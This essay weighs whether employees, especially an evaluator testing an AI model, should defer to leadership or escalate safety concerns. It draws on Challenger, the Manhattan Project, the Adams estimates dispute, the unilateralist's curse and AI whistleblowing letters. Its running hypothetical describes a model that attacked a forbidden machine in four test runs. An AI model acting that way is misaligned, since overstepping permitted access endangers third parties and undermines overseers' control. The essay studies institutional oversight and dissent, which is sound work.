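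On Vaughan's account, the important decisions came years before the teleconference. Each time the O-rings came back damaged, engineers and managers studied the damage, found reasons to accept it and flew again. They then judged the next flight's damage against what they had accepted before. The limit moved a little each time, and nobody noticed how far it had gone. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance. Hond (2025) writes in *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* that NASA came to see the O-rings as an acceptable risk because the shuttle kept coming back. Even the waivers were less reckless than they looked to the commission. In Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, Vaughan recalls finding that actions she had taken for rule violations were "completely in accordance with NASA rules".

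Some of the testimony supports Vaughan's account. Boisjoly's main chart that night was unchanged from an earlier briefing, and it gave the reasons for continuing to fly as well as the danger. Mulloy said he had not told Aldrich about the O-rings because the launch broke no rule and he thought the problem should be settled at his own level. But Aldrich said the rules required managers to bring critical problems to him. Vaughan explains well why experienced people found the risk acceptable, but less well why they left Aldrich out of an argument that had lasted more than two hours.

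The advice for staff depends on which explanation is right. If Marshall bullied Thiokol, Lund needed to be more stubborn on 27 January. If Vaughan is right, the engineers would have done better to speak up years earlier, when everyone first accepted damage they had not expected. Similarly, suppose the evaluator's company releases the model with four unexplained runs and nothing goes wrong. When a colleague finds six such runs in the next model, her manager will remember that four caused no problems.

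### Having to prove that it will fail

Thiokol normally had to convince NASA that its boosters were ready to launch, but on the night before Challenger's launch, Lund found himself trying to convince NASA that they were not. "The roles kind of switched," he told the commission. He said he hadn't noticed the change until days later, though Boisjoly noticed it at the time. Seventeen years later, Columbia's managers also demanded that their engineers prove the shuttle was unsafe.

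The burden of proof can determine a decision even when the evidence is the same. Suppose an engineer thinks a launch has a 1 in 10 chance of disaster. Her estimate is enough to stop the launch if NASA's rule is to launch only when the chance is below 1 in 1,000, but not if the rule is to launch unless someone shows that disaster is more likely than not.

The physicist Richard Feynman, who sat on the commission, pointed out to Boisjoly that he could never have proved the seals would fail, because five of them didn't. The two boosters had six such joints between them. Imagine that the engineers had somehow known that each joint had a 1 in 6 chance of failing in the cold, independently of the others. The chance that all six would hold is

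(5/6)⁶ ≈ 0.33,

so NASA would lose the shuttle about two times in three. Yet each joint, taken by itself, would probably hold. Even with perfect knowledge of the odds, the engineers could not have proved that the launch would fail.

An organisation that required proof of perfect safety would never launch anything, because nobody can prove that about a rocket or an AI model. But Thiokol's engineers were asking only to wait a few days for warmer weather, so weak evidence should have been enough, though closing the shuttle programme for a year would have required much stronger evidence.

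The evaluator's manager says that the model passed every required test, which puts the burden of proof on her. She could ask him whether those tests would have caught the behaviour she saw. If not, the results provide very little information about it.

### The bomb that Germany was not building

Many scientists joined the Manhattan Project because they feared that Hitler would get an atomic bomb first. The Germans had decided by the end of 1942 that a bomb project was unlikely to succeed, but the Allies didn't know this. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American project, ordered the Alsos mission to find out how far the Germans had got. It followed the Allied armies into Europe and seized papers, equipment and scientists. By November 1944 its scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, had concluded that Germany had no bomb and wasn't likely to have one soon, according to the Nuclear Museum's *The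 Race for the Bomb*.

The news did not reach everyone who had joined because of Germany. One who heard it was Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who had come with a team of British scientists to Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb. In a 1989 interview with the historian Martin Sherwin, *Joseph Rotblat's Interview*, he says that James Chadwick, the head of the British team, told him in October 1944 that the Germans were not working on a bomb. Sherwin was surprised, because Alsos had not yet found its evidence by then and Los Alamos learned of it much later. Rotblat was sure of the date and thought Chadwick had heard earlier intelligence.

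Scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory seem to have heard nothing. In June 1945 seven of them, chaired by the physicist James Franck, sent the government a report on the political consequences of the bomb, *The Franck Report, June 11, 1945* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945). They wrote that they had lived in "constant apprehension" of German progress "to the last day of the European war". They were partly explaining why they had built such a weapon, so they may have overstated their fear. If they meant it literally, they spent six months in a race that Goudsmit knew they had already won. Staff who aren't told that a project's purpose has gone can't ask their leaders to reconsider it for that reason.

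### Rotblat leaves

Rotblat already had doubts. In March 1944 Groves had come to dinner at the Chadwicks' house, where Rotblat was living, and remarked that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. At the time, thousands of Soviet soldiers were dying every day fighting Germany. Rotblat was shocked but said nothing to Groves. After hearing Chadwick's news in the autumn, he made up his mind and asked to go home.

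The head of security at Los Alamos then produced a thick file with accusations that Rotblat planned to parachute into Poland and give the secrets of the bomb to the Soviets. Rotblat says in *Rotblat Account* that he could easily refute it because the agents had invented conversations and put dates on them. The security chief conceded that the file was worthless but still insisted that Rotblat tell nobody why he was leaving. The official reason for his departure was worry about his wife, who was still in Poland. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve 1944.

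John Holdren, in *Retrospective*, calls Joseph Rotblat the only scientist who left the Manhattan Project on moral grounds once it was clear that the Germans would fail to build a bomb. His departure did not slow the project, because he was one physicist in an enormous programme. His colleagues thought he had left for family reasons, so nobody could learn from his example.

But he may have wanted only to stop contributing to something he thought wrong, not to stop the project. If so, he succeeded on the day he left. He had worked on the bomb only to deter Hitler from using one, and he felt more responsible than most because he had begun work on it in Britain on his own initiative.

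### The Franck Report and the Szilard petition

Franck and his colleagues wanted to change the decision. They said they had no authority on national policy, but they felt a "duty" to speak because they belonged to a small group that knew of a danger "of which the rest of mankind is unaware". They suggested that the United States demonstrate the bomb to representatives of other nations in a desert or on a barren island before using it on anyone.

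Their argument was meant to work whether or not the world could agree to control nuclear weapons:

- If it could, a surprise attack on Japan would make other countries distrust the United States and ruin the chance of an agreement.
- If it could not, an arms race would begin as soon as the United States revealed the bomb, so the country should put that off and increase its lead.

The Franck Report, written by Manhattan Project scientists in June 1945, estimated that other countries would take three or four years to overcome the American lead. The scientists were well qualified to judge this, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. But they also had to guess how Japan's leaders would respond to a bomb, how allied governments would feel about it and what American voters would accept, and they had no special knowledge of these things.

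The report angered officials so much that military censors inked out parts of it. Five days after the date on the report, four scientists who advised the government on the bomb, including Los Alamos director Robert Oppenheimer, wrote that they could not suggest a demonstration likely to end the war.

Leo Szilard, another of the report's seven signers, wrote a petition to President Truman. The first version, *Leo Szilard's Petition to the President* (Szilard, 1945), was dated 3 July and asked Truman not to use atomic bombs at all in the present phase of the war. It got 59 signatures in Chicago. Szilard rewrote it to win more support. *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945) asked Truman not to use the bomb unless he had published detailed terms for Japan's surrender and Japan had refused them, and even then to consider his moral responsibilities before deciding. Szilard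 had dropped his main demand, and the new version got 70 signatures, including his own, eleven more than the first.

Szilard also chose different arguments from the Franck group. In *Petition Request from Szilard to Edward Teller* (1945), he explained that the petition rested on "purely moral considerations" because a short text could not deal properly with arguments about expediency. The scientists therefore avoided making forecasts about Japan, but Truman's advisers could agree with every word of the petition and still think that the bomb would save lives.

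Mitchell's *The First Nuclear Protest* describes the petition drive, and a Portside version of the article adds that on 4 July Groves wrote to Churchill's science adviser for advice on how to combat Szilard. The petition went up through official channels, but Truman apparently never saw it before the United States bombed Hiroshima on 6 August. Officials later drew up lists that marked each signer as "Important" or "Not Important" and often noted when the person had left the project. Gene Dannen, who published a transcription of the petition, infers that they used the lists to retaliate. That is plausible, but the lists alone don't show that anyone lost a job for signing.

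The scientists might have done better if they had started sooner. The final petition is dated 17 July, a day after the first bomb test. If Goudsmit's conclusion had reached Chicago in November, they would have had almost nine months to argue instead of the eight weeks between the Franck Report and Hiroshima. They would probably still have failed, because Groves had never thought the bomb was only for Germany, and the war with Japan gave Truman a reason to use it that was unrelated to Germany.

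### People who thought the decision was not theirs

Most people in both cases neither argued for long nor left. Rotblat asked his Los Alamos colleagues why they stayed, both before he left and long afterwards. The most common reason was curiosity about whether the bomb would work, and those who gave it thought the debate over its use should wait until after the test. Others believed the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and planned to speak up once there was peace. A few agreed with Rotblat but feared for their careers. Rotblat says the majority had no moral scruples and were content to let others decide how to use their work.

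Rotblat was not a neutral judge of people who had made the opposite choice. Some of that majority may have believed, reasonably, that an elected president should decide how to fight a war. Those who meant to wait until after the test had little time for a debate, because the United States bombed Hiroshima three weeks later. Those who meant to wait for peace could speak up only after both bombs had been dropped on Japan. An evaluator who plans to raise her doubts after the release runs the same risk of raising them too late.

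At Thiokol, Bob Ebeling called the first meeting about the cold on the afternoon before the Challenger launch. He agreed with Boisjoly but did not confront the managers that night. The Online Ethics Center reports that ten years later Ebeling said he should have done more. Boisjoly, who had argued until nobody would listen, believed he had done all he could, which the engineers who said little in the caucus could not claim.

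### Why restraint is harder to win

NASA managers had already postponed Challenger's launch once that day, at 12:36 in the afternoon, because of high crosswinds. Nobody had to prove that the wind would wreck the shuttle, because the managers knew what to do about wind. But they had no launch rule for the temperature of the O-rings, so when the engineers asked for a delay, they were asking the managers to give up a decision that the managers thought was theirs. A request for photographs or test results leaves that decision with the managers. The evaluator would have found it much easier a month ago to get her manager to agree that any attack on a forbidden machine would hold the release, so that in holding it he would be following his own rule.

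The downside of waiting is also easy to see. Mulloy could count the days until April, and Truman could estimate how many soldiers might die while he waited for Japan to surrender. The Franck group answered that holding back might save more American lives in the future, but nobody could name those people or say when they would have died. In the evaluator's company, everyone will know by Tuesday that the launch is late and who asked for the delay.

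If restraint prevents an accident, there may be no evidence that it did. Suppose Lund had refused to change his mind. NASA would have waited for a warmer day, Challenger might well have flown safely, and Hardy and Mulloy would have remembered that Thiokol delayed a launch over dirty grease. The engineers could not have proved that they had saved seven lives. Staff who ask an AI company to stop a training run face the same problem.

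A request for information usually produces some answer, as it did in Cuba with the U-2 photographs. The evaluator can therefore improve her chances by tying the delay to a test. If she asks the company to hold the release until she has rewritten the exercises and rerun them, her manager will know when the delay ends and will learn whether it was worthwhile. Thiokol's engineers could have made a similar request, because they had wanted data on cold rubber since October and a delay would have given them time to collect it.

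## Reasons to defer to leadership

The evaluator's manager may be right to refuse even a short delay that ends with a test. Cuba, Columbia and Challenger, where such refusals look foolish, are a biased sample, because nobody appoints a commission to study a launch that went well after an engineer objected to it.

People who think staff should usually defer to leadership make seven main arguments. Each is a strong argument against some of the six steps a staff member could take, but a very weak one against others.

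### Who answers for the decision

An executive is accountable for everything that follows from releasing a model, while the evaluator who tests it is accountable only for her tests. If she could stop a release, she would have power over her colleagues' jobs and the investors' money without having to explain her decision to any of them.

Sherman Kent, a Yale historian who later ran the CIA's estimates office, knew that leaders resent advisers for not sharing the risks of action. *The Kent-Kendall Debate of 1949*, by the CIA analyst Jack Davis, retells Kent's joke that the Light Brigade's intelligence officer was surely high on the list of survivors of its charge at Balaclava. In a later paper, Davis (2003) held that leaders who are accountable for acting are entitled to question and test their analysts' judgements.

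But an executive can't question a judgement he has never heard. Aldrich couldn't weigh the objections of Thiokol's engineers because they never reached him. The evaluator's manager won't be the one answering to the board, so this argument gives the evaluator a reason to escalate. It counts against what she might do afterwards, such as refusing to accept an informed decision or withholding her signature to block it.

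The argument for deferring to leadership is weaker as an objection to telling a regulator. A hospital whose computers the model attacks never gave the executive authority over its safety, and his resignation won't repair much of the damage. A regulator does answer to the public, at least indirectly.

### One risk among several

She sees the four runs, while the executive also sees the other teams' results, the contracts and the budget. Pherson and Pherson's textbook reminds intelligence analysts that decision makers have other sources and must consider what each option implies for policy and choose how much risk to take.

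Specialists also raise false alarms, and Kent thought their position led them to do so. *Sherman Kent's Final Thoughts on Analyst-Policymaker Relations*, edited by Davis, presents Kent's lecture notes from the early 1970s. Kent wrote that analysts dread a disaster they failed to warn about, so they tend to warn too often, and their readers know it. A warning about a minor crisis in a small country might occupy a hundred officials, so it was much easier for analysts to warn than for officials to prepare.

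Even a good evaluator will raise mostly false alarms if serious faults are rare. Suppose 2 in 100 releases have a serious fault, and she raises a concern about 90 per cent of the faulty releases and 10 per cent of the sound ones. Over 1,000 releases, she raises 18 justified concerns and 98 unjustified ones. Her manager can therefore respect her work and still expect any particular concern to be unjustified.

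He would still be wrong to ignore her warning. Before she spoke, the chance of a serious fault was 2 per cent, and now it is 18 in 116, or almost 16 per cent. It is probably a false alarm, but a fault is nearly eight times as likely as he thought, which is a good reason to spend an afternoon checking.

Her incomplete view therefore counts against insisting on a long delay on her word alone. It counts even more against going public, for which De George wanted evidence that would persuade an impartial outsider. It hardly counts against the memo, because the manager's view is also incomplete and the executive can combine the two only if he hears both. Kent's own remedy was more discussion between analysts and officials.

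### The unilateralist's curse

Suppose 100 employees know about a problem, and going public would in fact do more harm than good. All of them think about it honestly. Each has an independent 2 per cent chance of wrongly judging that disclosure would help. The chance that at least one of them discloses is

1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87.

Although each employee is right 98 times in 100, the group gets it wrong 87 times in 100, because one employee acting on a mistaken judgment is enough.

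When each member of a group can take an action alone, the member who most overestimates its value is the most likely to take it, even if nobody is selfish or biased. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) call this the unilateralist's curse. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, they compare it to an auction, where the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the prize. In their model, each person's estimate is the true value of the action plus a random error. If the true value is one standard deviation below zero, there is about an even chance that at least one person in a group of four will take the action.

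The numbers look very different if the 100 employees write to a director instead. On average, two of them will send a mistaken memo. If the director wrongly orders a delay in response to one mistaken memo in ten, and her errors are independent as well, the chance of any mistaken delay is

1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.18.

She can also end the delay the next morning, whereas nobody can take back a newspaper story.

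The curse even gives the evaluator a reason to write the memo. Bostrom and colleagues' first proposed remedy is to share data and reasoning, because people who learn what the others know may stop disagreeing. Employees could also agree that nobody will go public unless five of them independently think it right. On the same assumptions, that would lower the chance of a mistaken disclosure from 87 per cent to about 5 per cent.

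If talking doesn't settle the matter, the paper advises the evaluator to "comply in action, defy in thought". She may still believe that the release is a mistake, and tell her colleagues so, but she leaves the decision to whoever has authority over it.

The curse also applies to vetoes. If a release needed 100 signatures and each signer had a 2 per cent chance of wrongly withholding hers, 87 per cent of sound releases would not go ahead. Refusing to sign carries this risk when one missing signature blocks the release, but not when a refusal only sends the question to a director.

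The figure of 87 per cent depends on generous assumptions. If only five people know about the four runs, the chance of a mistaken disclosure is under 10 per cent. Colleagues who read the same logs also tend to make the same mistakes, and if they all erred together the chance would be only 2 per cent. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* considers people who treat the inaction of others as evidence, which makes them less likely to act wrongly. But if an evaluator's colleagues are all afraid of being fired, the evaluator learns little from the fact that none of them has gone public.

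Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although most people with access to them presumably thought that nobody should. Bostrom and colleagues admit that, historically, lone dissenters may have done more good than harm, a concession that *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* takes up. But they caution that people may remember the successes better than the failures. They also suggest that deference to authority may have suppressed so much independent action that the unilateralist's curse, by adding some, brought the total closer to the right amount. If so, the curse is a weaker reason for silence in a company whose employees are already frightened.

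Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, points out that institutions can absorb many individual mistakes. A chemist who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should pass it on, because later testing exists to catch the side effects. An evaluator can send a doubtful finding to a director for the same reason. Armstrong thinks the unilateralist's curse matters most for rare disasters, poorly regulated activities and new technologies, and he puts future AI in all three categories. That makes a careless disclosure about AI more worrying than most. But he also thinks large technology companies should distrust their own first judgement before they release something to very many people at once, so executives have to worry about the curse too.

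### Informing without advocating

In his 1949 book *Strategic Intelligence for American World Policy*, Kent argued that analysts should inform policy and leave the choice to others. Analysts should stand behind the people in charge and "call their attention to the stubborn fact they may be neglecting". If asked, they could analyse the alternatives, but "without indicating choice".

An analyst who wants a particular policy may start to favour the facts that support it, and leaders who know what she wants will discount whatever she tells them. Kent also thought that analysts who worked directly for policy officials would bend their findings to suit those officials, and that no administrative reform could prevent it. His solution was to keep analysts in a separate organisation but in constant contact with the people they served.

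On this view, the evaluator should tell the executive what happened in the four runs and what she cannot yet explain. She should not tell him to wait unless he asks for a recommendation. Kent's norm therefore counts against pressing for restraint, whether in a memo or a newspaper, but allows her to press for information.

Willmoore Kendall, a political scientist who reviewed the book, thought this gave leaders too little. He complained that analysts treated the future as "a tape all printed up inside a machine", when leaders needed to know which parts of it they could change, and that analysts' reports never considered alternatives to current American policy. An evaluator who followed Kendall would explain how the risk changes if the company waits two weeks, or releases the model without network access. Much later, *What If Sherman Kent Was Wrong?* (Brown, 2020) reopened the argument in a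 profession that still treats Kent's teaching as nearly sacred.

The two men disagree less than they seem to, since Kent would let the evaluator compare the options if the executive asked. He also wanted analysts to keep pressing a concern after first raising it. In his later lectures, he held that a warning was incomplete until the person warned "hears, believes, and acts", though acting might mean only calling colleagues together to discuss it. By that standard, the evaluator's warning to the executive is still incomplete.

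Kent did not always defer to leadership himself. In 1946 the State Department broke up his research unit and assigned its staff to the policy bureaus. He resigned and then wrote the book.

### Sam Adams and the size of the enemy

The CIA analyst Sam Adams tested Kent's distinction in a years-long dispute. In 1966 he was comparing American estimates of the Viet Cong, the Communist forces in South Vietnam, with the Viet Cong's own records. The CIA estimated 1,400 Communists in Phu Yen province, but the Viet Cong listed 11,000. On 22 August he circulated a memo arguing that American estimates of the whole force were off by as many as 200,000, according to Vietnam War Commemoration's *Week of December 21*.

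The number mattered because officials measured progress by the ratio of their own troops to the enemy's. If Adams was right, the United States would have to send many more soldiers or leave.

Most of the people in dispute were guerrillas and part-time village militia. General William Westmoreland, the American commander, didn't think the irregulars were really soldiers. He also feared that if he counted them as enemy forces, his men would take it as permission to kill civilians.

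As a CIA memorandum written in the agency's defence points out, most of the senior officers responsible for intelligence on the war had heard Adams's views. He went to a conference on the numbers in Honolulu in February 1967 and gave full briefings to the board that drafted national estimates. In September he joined the team that the CIA sent to Saigon to agree figures with the military. The CIA gave way to the military there, and the final estimate left the militia out of its totals.

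In January 1968 the Communists attacked cities across South Vietnam in the Tet offensive. Adams claimed that the attack would not have surprised the United States if it had accepted his figures. According to the publisher's description of his memoir, *War of Numbers*, he quit the agency in 1973. In a May 1975 *Harper's* article, he accused military intelligence of deliberately underestimating the enemy to keep up optimism about the war. The historian Edwin Moïse includes the article in his guide to the dispute.

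Harold Ford, a former CIA officer, argues in *CIA and the Vietnam Policymakers* that Tet came as a shock because the military deliberately understated the enemy's strength and American officials misread its intentions. This supports Adams on the numbers but not his larger claim, since a correct count would not have shown when the attack was coming.

Adams was arguing about the size of the enemy force, which was an analyst's job. Kent's norm would have required him to stop if he had instead been demanding withdrawal from Vietnam. Kent had wanted analysts to be independent so that officials with a stake in the answer couldn't pressure them to change it.

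Westmoreland's fear for civilians was a decent reason to keep the militia off a list of targets, but not to keep them out of an estimate for the president. The agencies could have given him two totals, one with the militia and one without, and explained the difference.

The evaluator may face the same kind of dispute. If her manager reads an accurate report of the four runs and still wants to release the model, Kent would say she should leave the decision to him. But if he asks her to label the runs as test errors and drop them from the report, he is changing the estimate, and she should resist that even if she has no opinion about the release.

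### Secrets and "carte blanche"

The evaluator promised confidentiality partly because logs like hers could help an attacker. Colleagues who expect her to break that promise will also tell her less.

In June 2024 Joshua Achiam, who worked at OpenAI, criticized the *Right to Warn* letter in a series of posts on X addressed to its signers. He thought the letter would "in effect give safety staff carte blanche to make disclosures at will". He warned that product teams would stop inviting safety staff to sensitive meetings if those staff might later sink a launch or attack it in public. Achiam accepted that whistleblowers need some protection, but thought it would have been enough to protect discussion of risks that didn't reveal confidential material. Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced much of the thread in his blog post *OpenAI #8*.

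Achiam's phrase "carte blanche" exaggerates what the letter asked for. The letter, printed in full in VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety*, asks companies not to retaliate against employees who publish risk-related confidential information "after other processes have failed". Under its terms, employees should never release more than necessary, and they must first try an adequate anonymous process once one exists. At a company without such a process, however, the letter would leave them free to go to the public, which is closer to Achiam's description.

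In *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, Saunders, one of the signers, gives an example of how raising concerns should work. A company promises to answer concerns within 30 days. An employee called Eve waits 30 days, hears nothing, and talks to a reporter, revealing as little as she can. Saunders would think she had acted badly if she had skipped the process and posted trade secrets on Twitter.

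Eve's case is easier than the evaluator's because nobody answered Eve. The evaluator's manager did answer, and a director might also refuse after considering her concern. Achiam is right to worry if the evaluator may treat every answer she dislikes as a failed process. But if any answer satisfies the process, the company can ignore every concern as long as it replies. Someone other than the evaluator and the company needs to judge whether the answer was adequate.

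Mowshowitz thought the letter's promise about confidential information went too far, though he didn't think the letter amounted to carte blanche. He thought employees should break confidence only in an extreme case, and should then accept the consequences. Amanda Askell of Anthropic disputed Achiam's prediction about meetings. She wrote that colleagues brought her into launch discussions knowing she might delay a launch, because they trusted her to be reasonable.

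Confidentiality is a strong reason not to hand over the logs, but a weaker reason not to tell a regulator that the company has four results it can't explain. Inside the company, confidentiality mainly affects whom she tells and how. A director who approves releases can presumably see the evidence about them.

### Saving influence

An evaluator who contests every release can tire her manager, even if she is always right. If the manager stops listening, she has no influence left when a release is truly dangerous. Kent made a similar point in 1965 when he warned that analysts who put influence ahead of credibility might end up with neither.

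In *Ten people on the inside* (January 2025), the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris describes how little influence some staff may have. He imagines a company that is in a hurry, pays lip service to AI risk and employs ten people who are worried that its models may not behave as intended. The ten have to "tread lightly", and they keep their jobs by making it easier for the company to let them work than to fire them. Their safety measures must therefore use little computing power, perhaps 3 per cent of the company's total, and must not get in other people's way. Shlegeris thinks they could still substantially reduce the risk, and he usually advises such people not to quit if the company has few other safety staff.

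Several readers doubted that the ten staff could achieve much without making anyone else's work harder. One replied that there were "approximately zero useful things" they could do under that constraint, and guessed that they would get closer to 0.3 per cent of the computing power. If he is right, the ten would keep their influence but achieve almost nothing with it.

Whether an evaluator should press a concern now can depend on how likely a more important argument is to arise later. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that pressing now has a 20 per cent chance of preventing damage of 100, an expected gain of 20. It would also annoy her manager, cutting her chance of winning a later argument over damage of 500 from 30 per cent to 20. If the later argument has an even chance of arising, pressing now brings an expected loss of 0.5 × 0.1 × 500 = 25, so she should wait. If it has only a 30 per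 cent chance of arising, the expected loss is 15, so she should press now.

An employee who defers now to save her objections for a more important dispute is guessing that one will come. She can always imagine a more important dispute, so if she reasons this way every time, she will never speak up. She can guard against this by deciding in advance what would make her press a concern and telling a colleague.

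Staying silent can also damage credibility. Kent observed that analysts lose some credibility with each false alarm, but may lose it for good if an earlier false alarm makes them fail to warn of something important. Saving influence is a better reason to avoid repeating a request that leadership has understood and refused, or fighting over small things, than to leave four attacks on a forbidden machine out of a report. Even Shlegeris's ten are supposed to gather concrete evidence of risk so the company will take it more seriously.

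### A less careful rival

If the evaluator's company is the most careful in its field, and a two-week delay lets a careless rival take the lead, her caution may make the world more dangerous. Leadership may sincerely believe that staying in front is the best way to make AI safer.

The argument about rivals applies only to holding back a release, because rivals gain nothing if an employee runs another test while the release goes ahead. It is also much stronger against a year's delay than against a two-week one. And it assumes that the company's rivals are worse, which can't be true for every company that believes it.

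The unilateralist's curse applies to companies too. If ten companies could each release a dangerous kind of model, and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging it safe, the chance that at least one releases it is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent. The chance is higher if each company also believes that another will release it anyway.

The companies could also agree to slow down together. In July 2026, employees of several AI companies signed a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, calling for the tools and mechanisms that would make this possible. The signers from OpenAI include its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Achiam, who criticized the earlier letter, according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Anthropic endorsed the letter. An evaluator who accepts that her company can't safely wait alone can still press it to seek a joint agreement.

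AI companies must be able to keep to a position to make such an agreement with the government, and some people in Washington doubt that researchers allow this. Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, reports that policymakers were frustrated with AI companies that opposed regulation at some points and supported it at others. One unnamed source close to the administration said that researchers had "neutered" OpenAI and that it no longer led on policy. A government has less reason to bargain with a company, even over the restraint that the researchers want, if it can't tell what the company will support next month.

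This is weak evidence of real damage. A White House official told the same reporter that OpenAI had been an incredible partner. OpenAI called its internal debate a good thing and said it based its positions on what it saw in its own technology. If that is true, some of its changes in position may have been reasonable responses to new facts. The researchers were also scarce, highly paid scientists who disputed company strategy in public, whereas an evaluator who writes to a director about four test runs doesn't confuse officials in Washington.

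### If all seven arguments are right

If the evaluator accepts all seven arguments, she has no duty to call a journalist or resign. She should not withhold her signature to block the release, and she should stop asking for a delay once the executive responsible for the release has understood the four runs and refused.

She still has to make sure he understands them. She owes him a short written account of what the model did, the two possible explanations, and what monitoring cannot catch until a customer has been harmed. If her manager won't pass it on, she has to bypass her manager. She only has to do this for an odd result that could change the decision.

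She also has to either keep the four runs in the test report or keep her name off it. If new exercises produce the same attack, she has to go back to the executive.

If he reads her account on Sunday night, understands it and releases the model on Monday anyway, she has done what she owed.

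## Why people stay silent, and whether speaking up works

Even that modest list depends on two assumptions, that the evaluator can bring herself to write to the executive and that the company will decide better if she does. Researchers have tested both, though mostly on students, nurses and pilots rather than people who test AI models.

### What people think they would do

At a university in Amsterdam, a stern man in formal clothes asked students to help him recruit their friends for an experiment on sensory deprivation, in which volunteers would be unable to see or hear for some time. He told each student that all six people he had already tested in Rome had panicked and some had hallucinated. Two had asked him to stop, he said, but he had carried on to avoid spoiling his data. He asked the student to write an enthusiastic message to friends they had named, using words such as "exciting"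 and "superb" and leaving out the harm. He left the student alone for three minutes to think, and then for seven minutes at a computer in another room. That room also had a mailbox and forms from the university's research committee for reporting him anonymously.

The sensory deprivation study did not exist. *To defy or not to defy* (Bocchiaro, Zimbardo and van Lange, 2012) measured how many of 149 students would write the message, how many would refuse and how many would report the experimenter. Another 138 students predicted, from a description of the situation, what they themselves would do and what the average student would do.

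| | Obey | Refuse | Report him |
|---|---|---|---|
| What students predicted for themselves | 3.6% | 31.9% | 64.5% |
| What they predicted for the average student | 18.8% | 43.9% | 37.3% |
| What students did | 76.5% | 14.1% | 9.4% |

Of the 149 students, 123 wrote the message the experimenter asked for, including nine of the 14 who later reported him. They did so even though the people at risk were their own friends and he had very little power over them. He was giving them €7 or course credit, and they could leave at any time without penalty.

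Personality tests did not distinguish the students who obeyed from those who refused or reported. But there were only 14 whistleblowers, so the tests could easily have missed a real difference, and the researchers said they would have needed more than 250 participants to look for one properly. They also noticed that the 21 students who refused without reporting tended to lose interest in everything else in the room. Some may never have realised they could do more than refuse. An evaluator who withholds her signature may likewise feel she has dealt with the problem, even though nobody above her manager knows about it.

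These were students dealing with a stranger for 40 minutes, so the results can't be used to estimate how many evaluators will write a memo. Compliance also varies a great deal with what the authority asks for. *Defying unjust authority* (Bocchiaro and Zimbardo, 2010) describes an earlier experiment in which people were told to make increasingly hostile comments to someone who kept failing a task. Only 30 per cent obeyed to the end. Training may matter too. In *Neuro-cognitive specificities in prosocial disobedience*, officer cadets were ordered to give another person electric shocks. They disobeyed less often than civilians had in previous work, although every cadet refused at least once.

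Experiments like the one in Amsterdam also depend on participants believing a false story. The researchers there dropped 11 students who were suspicious, but others may have had doubts they didn't mention. *A novel experimental approach to study disobedience to authority* describes an experiment that avoids this problem by telling participants everything and using real shocks.

The gap between what people predicted they would do and what participants did is harder to explain away than the 9.4 per cent. Almost everyone who heard the experiment described thought they would defy the experimenter, and most thought they would do better than the average student. Anyone who reads about the night before the Challenger launch and feels sure they would have telephoned Aldrich is making the same kind of prediction.

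### A doctor on the telephone

Nurses similarly overestimated how likely they were to refuse a doctor's unsafe order. In 1966 the psychiatrist Charles Hofling and his colleagues published an experiment on 22 nurses working on hospital wards. A man none of them knew telephoned each nurse, said he was a doctor and told her to give a patient 20 milligrams of a drug called Astroten. The label listed a maximum daily dose of 10 milligrams, and hospital rules did not allow nurses to take such an order by telephone. Twenty-one of the 22 were on their way to give the drug, which was harmless, when an observer stopped them. Hofling's team described the same situation to 33 other nurses and nursing students, and 31 said they would not have given the drug.

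Eleven years later Steven Rank and Cardell Jacobson repeated the experiment with two changes. They ordered an overdose of a drug the nurses knew well, Valium, and they let the nurses talk to colleagues. This time only two of 18 were ready to give it. Because both things changed at once, we can't tell which mattered more, and nurses may also have become more willing to question doctors in the meantime. But the difference between 21 out of 22 and 2 out of 18 is much too large to be explained by chance or by the character of nurses.

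The evaluator is better placed than Hofling's nurses because she knows her exercises thoroughly and can show the four runs to a colleague. But she is worse placed than either group of nurses in one respect, because they could read the maximum dose on a label and she has no set limit for the number of unexplained attacks.

### What employees keep to themselves

Most silence at work is about something less dramatic than an order to harm someone. Frances Milliken, Elizabeth Morrison and Patricia Hewlin interviewed 40 employees in consulting, finance, media and other industries for a 2003 article, and 34 of them remembered at least one important issue they had felt unable to raise with a boss. They most often said they feared being seen as troublemakers or complainers. Many also thought that speaking up would change nothing.

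The study covered only forty people, and it counted anyone who had kept quiet about even one issue in their career. The issues also included pay and a colleague's poor work, so we can't use the study to estimate how often people keep quiet about danger. It does suggest that the evaluator may be less afraid of losing her job than of becoming someone her colleagues don't want in meetings.

The limited evidence from AI companies fits this pattern. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a study in which AI workers did not voice safety concerns in front of colleagues because they feared for their reputations. When the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon publicly resigned that September, a colleague wrote in a staff group chat, "It's what we've all been saying." *'Gambling with our lives'* (Irish Times, 2026) quotes the message and reports similar conversations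 at OpenAI, Meta and Google, based on interviews with a dozen employees. A dozen people willing to talk to a newspaper are not a representative sample of several thousand. But if many of those who stay quiet in a meeting agree with each other in the chat afterwards, each may mistake the others' silence in the meeting for confidence in the product.

Better numbers may come from a survey by AIWI, a nonprofit that works on protections for AI employees. In June 2026 it was asking staff at six large AI developers what stops them from speaking up, and it has promised a report. AIWI faces resistance from the industry. According to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, one AI company sent it a cease-and-desist letter over a campaign that asked the company's employees whether they wanted internal whistleblowing channels.

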